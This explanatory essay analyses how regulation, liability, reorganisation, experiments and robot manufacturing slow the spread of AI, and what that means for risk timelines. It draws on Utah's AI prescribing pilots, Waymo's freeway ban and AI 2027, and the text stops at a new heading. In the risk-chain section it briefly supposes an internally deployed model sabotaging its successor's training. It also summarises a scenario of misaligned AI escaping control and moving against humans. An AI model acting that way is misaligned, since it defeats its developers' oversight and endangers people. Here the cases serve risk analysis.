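# Institutional and Physical Barriers to the Spread of AI, and What They Do to Models of AI Risk

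## What diffusion barriers are and where they enter a model of AI risk

A diffusion barrier is anything that delays or prevents the effects of an ability that an AI system already has. Economists and historians have long studied such delays with older technologies, especially electricity. These barriers matter to the study of AI risk because forecasting what AI will be able to do is not enough to predict whether or when it will hurt anyone.

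"Thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and so handle hard questions better, are a small example. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that hardly anyone was using them nearly a year after their first release. ChatGPT users had to know that a better model existed and pick it from a menu, and most never did. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switcher that picks the model automatically.

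The capability (what a system can do when tested) already existed, but adoption, the decision of a person or organisation to use the product, came later. The adoption lag is the time between an ability existing and its wide use. Here the barrier was a habit and an awkward menu, and a software update removed it. Other barriers last much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of not modernising have become enormous.

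Institutional barriers include rules, liability, procurement, habits and the structure of organisations. Physical barriers are the need for materials, energy and machines, and the time that experiments take. A company can copy a model in minutes, but building another factory takes much longer.

### Two views of how fast AI will change the world

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It divides the path from research to effect into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products and applications that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision by an individual, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the broader social process by which adoption rises, and it may require changes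 to firms, norms and laws. A reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell gives a legal example in which the next version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool in large numbers.

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage. He splits the last part of the path into early adoption and adaptation.

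| Stage | Example | Measure | A limit on its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods (invention) | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herd towards the same ideas |
| Products (innovation) | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Models can do a task without doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users take time to learn |
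| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The thesis is that every stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does little to speed up the rest, and the economic and social transformation takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as their median expectation and put no probabilities on it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects. Their later guide describes a long causal chain from capability to impact, with benefits and risks arising when people deploy AI rather than when developers build it. Many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so a model cannot remove them by improving its own design. The thesis predicts slow effects even while capabilities rise fast, so on this view how good or bad a new model is should not change anyone's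 mind about the thesis.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI outruns those limits. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its best models to do AI research. By early 2026 it makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In January 2027 a newer model, which the company keeps to itself, triples the pace. By March OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, and by the end of the year its AI surpasses all humans at all tasks. The world outside changes much less at first. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander argues that this is possible because the self-improvement happens in a data centre, where it avoids most of the delays that factory construction and regulation impose. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 as the single most likely year, though their median estimates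 were somewhat later.

The scenario does include barriers. The 200,000 coders speed up OpenBrain's progress only fourfold, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other steps in the research become bottlenecks. The US Department of Defense wants the company's models but integrates them slowly because of its bureaucracy and procurement process. The authors do not think that such delays stop the process that matters most to them.

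Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the quantitative measures in the AI 2027 scenario was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that to about 75% in July 2026. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was already speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their calculation of the speedup relies on one estimate by the evaluator METR, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

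This is evidence about capability inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is mostly about what happens afterwards, and it could hold even if these forecasts all came true. They grant that self-improving AI would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

The two teams also agree on more than their titles suggest. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both accept that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI built and deployed within the next decade would not be one. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including learning on the job, but faster and cheaper. The teams disagree about how it would be developed. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it requires a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. The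 *AI 2027* team expects automated research to rapidly accelerate progress, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the resulting models would make calculations about what AI cannot do moot.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Some of the quarrel over dates arises because people are forecasting different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, separate three:

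- **Capability existence** is the first time a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment** is the point at which the ability is part of widely used products or workflows.
- **Societal transformation onset** is the point at which AI begins to have a measurable effect, at significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

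In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. With a similar delay for AI, a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most economically valuable work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delays for AI, since software spreads through the cloud almost at once and a capable enough system might help with its own deployment.

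Sarma and colleagues use "diffusion crux" for the question of how quickly AGI-level capabilities, once achieved, would transform the economy and society. A crux is a question whose answer would change people's forecasts. Those who expect rapid diffusion think that very capable systems will adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems, while commercial and geopolitical competition pushes everyone to adopt them. Those who expect slow diffusion point to regulatory approval, liability, reorganisation, the time needed to build robots and infrastructure, and public and political resistance. Sarma and colleagues call the present evidence mixed and doubt that more evidence of the same kind will settle the question. Settling it may require observing what happens when systems far more capable than today's meet actual barriers.

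Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is distinct from diffusion. A fast takeoff inside laboratories could coincide with slow diffusion outside them, and outsiders would then see little until the companies decided to deploy. Partly for this reason, the RAND paper proposes tying safety and security measures to capability. Labour and education policy can be tied to economic effects, which give more warning.

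### A risk model as a chain of steps

A risk model is an explicit account of the steps from an AI capability to a harm, with timings or probabilities. In the simplest version each step has a date at which AI becomes able to do what the step requires, and a lag, which is the time that barriers add. No step can begin before the previous one has finished, so:

finish of a step = max(finish of the previous step, date the step becomes possible) + lag

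The harm arrives when the last step finishes.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI that can do all of an accountant's job exists in 2028. Before most accountants lose their jobs, someone has to turn the model into a product, which takes a year, and then most employers have to buy it and reorganise around it, which takes another 15. The job losses arrive in 2044. Now suppose that the same model, at work inside the company that built it, sabotages the training of its successor. That requires only internal deployment, an AI company's use of its own models, so the lag might be a month and the harm arrives in 2028. If employers need three years instead of 15, the job losses move up to 2032, but the date of the sabotage stays the same because it doesn't depend on how long employers take.

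A barrier matters to a given risk only if it slows or blocks a step that the harm requires. Even then, if there are several routes to the harm, a barrier on the fastest one delays the harm at most until the next-fastest would have caused it. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain withholds a dangerous model from the public, but Chinese spies steal it within weeks. A barrier also adds no delay if something else is slower anyway. If a later step needs robots that will not exist until 2040, a law that holds up an earlier step until 2035 does not delay the harm.

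Delay improves safety only if somebody uses the time to prepare. A government that needs until 2035 to set up retraining for accountants will be ready nine years early if the harm comes in 2044, but three years late if it comes in 2032.

Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that risks arise at deployment is a claim that every chain includes a deployment step. Read literally, this is hard to dispute, because a model has to be run to cause harm. But a company that uses a model to do its own research has deployed it, without involving customers, courts or procurement offices. In the joint statement, both teams agree that rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. That is hard to reconcile with any view that all the serious risk arises only after diffusion.

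The other side's story also includes a slow step, which is automating the economy. In Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, the earliest date for misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) to move against humans is 2030, after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Physical barriers could slow that automation. If it took 20 years, as a sceptic might think, instead of the roughly three the scenario allows, the violent move against humans would shift from 2030 to 2047. It is much less clear that this would also delay loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them, because that could happen in the data centre before the economy is automated.

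### The adoption curve

Where a harm does need wide use, its lag depends on how wide. The usual description of a spreading technology is an S-shaped curve, the logistic:

share(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t50)))

Here share(t) is the fraction of eventual users who have adopted by year t, t50 is the year by which half of them have adopted, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The S shape follows from the assumption that new adoption is proportional both to the number of people who already use the technology, from whom others learn, and to the number who have yet to adopt it. Growth is therefore slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, and slow again at the end, when few people are left to adopt.

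When the share is 10%, exp(−k(t − t50)) = 9, so t = t50 − ln 9/k. When it is 90%, t = t50 + ln 9/k. The main part of the spread, from 10% to 90%, therefore takes 2 ln 9/k, or about 4.39/k, years. A 20-year spread means k ≈ 0.22, and a 4-year spread means k ≈ 1.1. The slow curve roughly matches Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades", while the fast one is closer to the pace of *AI 2027*.

More generally, adoption reaches a share p in the year t50 + ln(p/(1 − p))/k, which supplies the lag in the chain. The gap between a harm that needs 1% of firms to use some AI product and one that needs half of them is about 21 years on the slow curve and about four on the fast curve. A harm that needs only one user, such as a criminal group or an AI company, hardly depends on the curve.

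In the early years, the share doubles every ln 2/k years, which is a little over three years on the slow curve and about seven and a half months on the fast one. We could distinguish the two curves from early data if k stayed constant, but k can change. GPT-5's switcher sped up the use of thinking models by changing the product, and a new law could slow another technology just as abruptly.

The adoption share also depends on whether it counts people or hours of work. Narayanan contrasts a headline figure of 40% of American adults using generative AI with an estimate of 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The second figure measures intensity of use, or how much of their work people do with AI, rather than how many have tried it. On the slow curve, adoption takes about 16 years to rise from 2%, the midpoint of that estimate, to 40%.

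## How rules, liability and reorganisation slow adoption

In the accountant example, employers took 15 years to buy a finished product and reorganise around it. A lag that long would come from several institutional barriers, which differ in what triggers them and who can end them.

| Barrier | What triggers it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A law forbids a use until an official permits it | The regulator, or a legislature that changes the law |
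| Liability and insurance | Somebody would have to pay if the system did harm | Courts, legislatures, insurers, or a company willing to carry the risk |
| Checking the output | Mistakes are costly and hard to spot | The user, once the system is reliable enough |
| Professional resistance | AI takes over work that a profession controls | The profession, or whoever can overrule it |
| Procurement and security clearance | A government wants to buy the system or run it on secret data | The buying agency and its security officials |
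| Redesign of work | The gains depend on changing how an organisation works | Its managers, or new competitors |

A regulator can lift a ban in an afternoon, but nobody can order thousands of firms to finish reorganising by Friday.

### Prior approval

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), medical AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years before wide deployment. Regulatory approval takes up part of that time, and hospitals also have to fit the system into their clinics and train physicians. Software developers, who need no regulator's approval, widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release. The medical figure counts from a research result and the software figure from a product's release, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much delay approval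 adds. Abolishing approval would probably still leave a lag of some years.

Utah is trying to shorten the wait by relaxing its rules for one company at a time. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a rule for a single product if the agency regulating that trade also agrees. Its first clinical pilot was with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the state made exceptions to its laws on professional licensure, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing, among others.

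In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from approved creams and gels, and it does not treat severe cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision loosens. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. The next stage covers 500 patients, and the AI prescribes without prior approval while a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

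The state describes the process somewhat differently. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians approve each prescription at first, and later reviews are weekly and then monthly. To leave the first stage, a company needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians over hundreds of cases, and the AI must have caught every case it was supposed to refuse or hand over. A company that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage, however long it has been there.

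Testing an AI on a few hundred patients cannot rule out a low rate of serious errors. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no serious error in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 100 patients without a serious error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients without a serious error.

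For acne cream, 0.6% may be tolerable, since the wrong cream is rarely dangerous and a patient can stop using it. The same evidence would be far from sufficient for a cancer drug. Some of the delay in approving high-stakes systems therefore comes from collecting enough cases, and a more efficient regulator couldn't remove that part. Tests on old patient records can supply some of the cases sooner, but they don't show how patients and doctors will behave when the system is in use.

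Utah's change to Doctronic's terms fits this arithmetic. The AI was originally due to move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 in each group of medications, because a good record with one group is weak evidence of how it will perform with another.

These agreements last up to 12 months, and the state can extend them twice, by another 12 months each time. After that the old rule applies again, unless the legislature or the agency has changed it. Utah also cannot waive federal requirements. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in the ASCO article whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If it is, the company needs a second approval.

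### Liability and insurance

Utah's agreements allow an AI to prescribe, but patients can still sue for malpractice, and every prescription is issued under a human physician's name and licence. Before enrolling patients, the company must buy insurance that covers the AI's mistakes or show that it can pay for them itself. A physician who is responsible for thousands of prescriptions she never saw has good reason to insist on more checks than the state requires.

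This barrier has no set end date. Courts and legislatures can shift the risk to someone else, and insurers can lower their prices once they have seen enough claims to estimate it. But a new system has no claims history and can build one only through use. Companies with plenty of capital can carry the risk themselves, so the barrier is likely to hold back small firms for longer.

A good record does not settle the matter for ever, though, as Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, found out in November 2026.

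### How a rare failure closed the freeways to Waymo

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it has to file with a federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes over about 50 million driverless miles.

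On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways anyway. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to get past a line of Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The company says that no collisions or injuries resulted (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026), but the department called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety".

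Such events barely change an average. If all three cars on Route 101 had caused injury crashes, Waymo's injury-crash rate would have risen from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, still 82% below the human rate. The human rate also excludes freeways, so the comparison is little evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are on them.

The department had better evidence about this particular hazard. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction, and Waymo's corrective steps had evidently not worked. People work on foot in construction zones, and a car at freeway speed could kill several of them. Because Waymo's cars share their software, one car's mistake in a construction zone reveals more about the rest of the fleet than one person's mistake reveals about other drivers.

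A larger fleet also produces rare failures more often. Suppose a car meets a confusing road closure once every 100,000 miles and mishandles one in 50 of them, or one failure per five million miles. A test fleet driving a million miles a month would fail about once every five months, and a fleet driving 20 million a month would fail about four times a month. The public and the regulator would see more failures, quite possibly on video, even though the cars were no worse.

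California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere while it evaluated the problem. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The pause was the second freeway halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The state's ban lasts until Waymo can show that its corrections work. City-street rides continued.

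The cars did lack an ability here, since they could not reliably handle a closed road. The institutional barrier was the breadth of the response. The cars failed in a few construction zones but were banned from every freeway, presumably because "no freeways" is much easier to enforce than "no freeways with unexpected roadworks". Bengio and colleagues report that experts expect autonomous vehicles to remain limited in 2030, for reasons that include regulatory pushback, infrastructure and cultural resistance. The November ban fits that forecast, although it is only one case and could end quickly.

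### The cost of checking AI output

In offices and hospitals, the person using the AI usually has to catch its mistakes. Suppose that a task takes h minutes by hand, that checking the AI's version takes c minutes, and that a share e of its outputs is so bad that the worker has to start again. AI saves time only if

c + e × h < h, or c < (1 − e) × h

If a report takes an hour to write by hand and 30% of the AI's versions fail and have to be redone, using the AI saves time only if checking takes less than 42 minutes. As AI improves, the failure rate falls towards zero and checking takes up almost all the remaining time. To save that time too, somebody has to decide that the system no longer needs checking, which is hard to justify if a mistake could kill a patient. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor analyse highly consequential tasks separately from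 less consequential ones when they ask how fast AI will spread.

The Epic Sepsis Model is the usual example used to warn against trusting a developer's tests. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, built the model to score patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in internal validation. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

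In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or two thirds, so clinicians still had to watch for sepsis in patients without an alert. The model also raised alerts in 18% of stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

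These results come from a single health system, and the model was far simpler than current AI. It is still difficult to apply one hospital's results to another, because hospitals differ in their patients, their record-keeping and even their working definition of sepsis. Each therefore has some reason to repeat the test. If they all do, the total work of testing grows with the number of hospitals.

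Utah's pilots compare the AI with human doctors rather than requiring it to be perfect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires companies to publish both how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with one another. Deseret News (2026) reports Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, and Nolla gives a figure of more than 96% for its own system. Neither figure means much unless we also know how often two physicians would have agreed.

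In early data on Doctronic, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. When clinicians disagreed with the AI, it had generally been too cautious and the risk was mild. This is a reasonable case for less checking, but not a conclusive one, because two doctors and an AI can all agree on the wrong drug.

### Professional resistance

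Doctors can object to an AI system even when its decisions match their own. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that refilling a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions. They also argued that patients who renew without a proper assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years.

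The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Eleven of the Board's 14 members had signed the letter, but officials reminded the Board that its role is advisory. The profession did not delay the pilot, but it did gain influence over later ones. New proposals now go to a working group of the Board before approval, and most applicants have to revise them several times. About 40 proposals were waiting at the time of the state's slides, so these reviews and revisions could add up to a real delay.

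Physicians have an interest in protecting their incomes and status as well as their patients, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is behind an objection. But we can judge the objections on their merits. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) wrote to the state in May that staged pilots make human review episodic rather than continuous. This is true of the design, but whether it is dangerous depends on what the occasional reviews catch. Reviewers who check a 10% sample will find a common error quickly but may miss a rare one for months.

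Resistance elsewhere is less organised. *Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles* (Yang, Öge and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 staff at one British research university. Academics outside science and technology mostly worried about academic integrity and the culture of their subjects. Scientists, engineers and administrative staff were more likely to complain of unclear policies, poor infrastructure and other institutional constraints. Because the respondents were volunteers, the results don't show how common each complaint is. They do suggest that solving the problem of student cheating would do little to help administrators who lack an approved AI tool.

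### Government purchasing and security clearance

Governments often adopt AI late because they impose extra rules on themselves. An American federal agency generally needs a security authorisation, called FedRAMP, before it can use a commercial cloud service. Getting one has often taken suppliers a year or more, although the programme began testing a faster route with automated checks in 2025. Classified work takes longer still, because the model has to run on a separate network and the engineers who maintain it need clearances. A top-secret clearance can take most of a year, and the company may release several newer models in that time.

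A determined government could shorten most of these delays. Officials can grant waivers, accept another agency's authorisation or move a purchase to the front of the queue, and in a war or an arms race they probably would. A risk model that relies on slow military procurement should therefore assume a shorter lag in a crisis. Governments can also delay everyone else's adoption by controlling which models companies may release.

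### Why factories took decades to gain from electricity

The need to reorganise also slows adoption, and no official can waive it. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, is the classic account of this barrier. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They reached about half only around 1920. David linked roughly half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors.

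In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shaft, often on several floors of a heavy building. The first owners to electrify usually replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but left the work much as it was.

The larger gains came when engineers put a small motor on each machine. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But owners who had already paid for a steam factory's building and shafts had little reason to replace it as long as running it cost less than building and running a new one. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories. As a result, much of the change came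 only when old factories wore out or firms built new ones.

Many organisations now use AI without reorganising their work around it, as early electrifiers did with motors. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 15 AI and technology specialists at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations. Individual staff had taken up AI, but their organisations had no shared way of working with it. Data sat in separate systems, in-house expertise was scarce, and the organisations depended on outside vendors. Mission-critical uses stayed in pilots with close human oversight. Eleven of the 15 worked for environmental organisations, so the interviews are evidence of how the barrier works, not how widespread it is. Workers can also adopt AI before their organisation does, by using it without permission.

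The slowest part of David's story does not apply to AI, though, because a firm that adopts it doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out. AI mostly replaces labour, and a firm stops paying wages when the work stops, whereas a factory that is already paid for costs little to keep. Employers therefore have a stronger reason to switch than factory owners had. A new firm can also organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from older firms, without raising money for a plant. Unlike a dynamo, an AI system can also help with the reorganisation, at least by writing the software that connects a company's old databases.

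Other parts of the comparison hold up better. People still have to agree on who is responsible for what, learn new jobs and give up some old ones. Firms have already paid for their old software and long contracts, as they had for the shafts, and will keep them for the same reason. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers according to Bengio and colleagues, often lack the expertise and money to integrate AI. AI also poses a new difficulty because it changes so quickly. A manager who expects a much better model next year may sensibly put off redesigning a department around this year's.

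AI adoption in office work seems likely to take between a few years, as it did for coding assistants, and 40 years. Programmers can test what the AI writes and undo it if it fails, but hospitals and courts often can't.

### Which barriers also prevent harm

One way to tell whether a barrier protects people or only delays adoption is to ask what would happen if it were removed. If physicians stopped reviewing Nolla's first prescriptions, mistakes would reach patients. Hospitals adopted Epic's model with too little independent checking, and the cases it missed came to light afterwards. But if a charity's scattered databases were merged, its staff would get more done, with some added risk to privacy. Slow purchasing is mostly delay, because although the security review can find real weaknesses, the months spent waiting in a queue add no protection.

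*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) assessed 519 public summary reports on AI medical devices that had been through FDA review. It found substantial gaps in the evidence on every aspect of trustworthiness it considered, with limited improvement over time. These gaps don't show that the devices are unsafe, and the FDA may have seen more evidence than it published. But a hospital reading the reports could not tell how much protection the approval process had provided.

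A safety restriction can cause more harm than it prevents if it covers too much. At Waymo's reported rates, human drivers have about 310 more injury crashes per 100 million miles on city streets than Waymo would. Banning the whole service because of construction zones on freeways would therefore probably have led to more injuries than it prevented. California restricted only freeway driving, for which no such comparison exists, so we can't tell whether that ban will prevent injuries on balance.

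For safety, it also matters whether a barrier can be restored after something goes wrong. In Utah's care pilots, a company must report a severe injury to a patient within 24 hours, and the AI then returns to full physician review. Waymo's permit was similar because the state could withdraw freeway access after granting it. A long procurement process offers no such protection, because it ends when the agency buys the system.

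## How experiments, machines and energy slow AI's physical effects

Physical barriers would remain even if every regulator approved every AI product tomorrow and every firm had already reorganised. A new cancer treatment, for example, would still need years of testing, because it takes years to find out whose cancer comes back.

### Waiting for experiments

AI already produces ideas faster than many scientists can test them. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists on behalf of Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that for 44%, the main bottleneck had moved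 to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

The respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI. The backlog may also be longer because AI supplies more ideas, even if laboratories are testing as many as before. If the extra ideas are poor, leaving them untested does little harm.

Records of what scientists use AI for also suggest that it does little of the physical work. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI. According to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), data gathering takes up 28.6% of scientists' research time but only about 12% of the sessions. Scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI is least able to do, which includes most physical tasks. In the study's modelled scenarios, which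 are not forecasts, research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with today's AI and rises at most 15- or 16-fold if AI does every step that isn't physical.

Fields with more laboratory work have less to gain. Suppose a project takes W years of desk work (reading, planning, analysis and writing) and E years of experiments, and the two can't overlap. If AI makes the desk work s times faster, the project takes

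T = W/s + E

A project that needs two years of desk work and then three years of experiments takes five years without AI. If AI does the desk work ten times faster, the project takes 3.2 years. Even a more capable AI could not bring the total below three years, because the experiments would still take that long.

Running experiments side by side is a great help when there are hundreds of independent candidates to try, but it doesn't shorten E if each experiment depends on the last. Meyer reports in *AI accelerating scientific discovery* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that makes new materials, took 17 days to work through 58 targets because its furnace takes as long as any other. Ten such laboratories could try 580 materials in the same 17 days, but the first result would come no sooner.

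AI can save whole rounds of experiments by choosing better candidates. Suppose a laboratory tests ten molecules at a time, each round takes two months, and one molecule in 100 works. Finding one that works takes about 21 months on average. If AI raises the success rate to one in ten, the average falls to about three months. Protein design may be moving in this direction. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, at least as well as leading human experts.

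Better simulation could replace more of these rounds where researchers know the underlying rules or have plenty of measurements. Simulation can't supply measurements that nobody has taken, and Hall says the data needed to simulate larger and more complex experiments are hard to get. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but biologists still have to make a protein and test it in a living system to be sure what it does.

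Researchers can sometimes shorten the wait without simulating anything. Engineers age plastics in hot ovens to estimate how long they would last at room temperature, and cancer researchers measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of how long the patient lives. Both shortcuts can mislead. Heat can cause damage that never happens at room temperature, and some drugs shrink tumours without prolonging life. Researchers learned which shortcuts to trust by running the long studies, and may need to run them again for a new kind of drug or material.

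Robots don't yet remove much of the delay either. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that medical research is slowed by recruiting participants, which takes years, and by grants, which take 12 to 18 months from submission to award. A rich company can skip the grant and pay more hospitals to recruit, but it can't shorten a study that has to follow participants for five years.

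### How long a thousandfold increase in robots takes

Outside the laboratory, most physical work needs either people or machines, and somebody has to build the machines. If the number of robots doubles every D years, then after t years there are

N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/D)

where N0 is the number at the start. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, since 2^10 = 1,024. That is 50 years if D is five years, ten years if D is one year, and 2.5 years if D is three months.

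Most disagreements about robots are therefore about D. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how fast yearly production of five kinds of robot has been doubling. The last column extends each trend to a thousandfold rise, purely to show how much D matters.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Time to a thousandfold rise |
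|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 5 years |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 27 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 35 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 81 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The other trends can't continue forever either. Most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, and a thousandfold rise would mean about four new robots per person every year.

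Whether D matters to a risk depends on how many machines it would take to cause the harm. An AI might need hundreds of millions of robots to keep power stations, mines and chip factories running without people, but an attack with a few thousand drones would require no doublings.

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand would jump and production's doubling time, D, would fall. Denain and Rivière looked at earlier jumps in demand to estimate how far. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it, so D fell from about 37 months to eight. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. On that basis, D might fall to five to eight months for robot dogs and 10 to 16 months for more established kinds of robot.

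New factories take time even when money is unlimited. Builders in a hurry can finish one in six to nine months in China, but it takes two years or more in most Western countries. Humanoid robots need reducers, precision gears that convert a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year and each humanoid needs six, so robot makers could build at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output, even if they bought every reducer.

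If demand for humanoid robots jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They think reaching 16 million, a thousand times the 2025 figure, would take unusually good luck. But they assume that ordinary human managers and workers run everything, and they leave out robots that build other robots.

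### Robots that build robots

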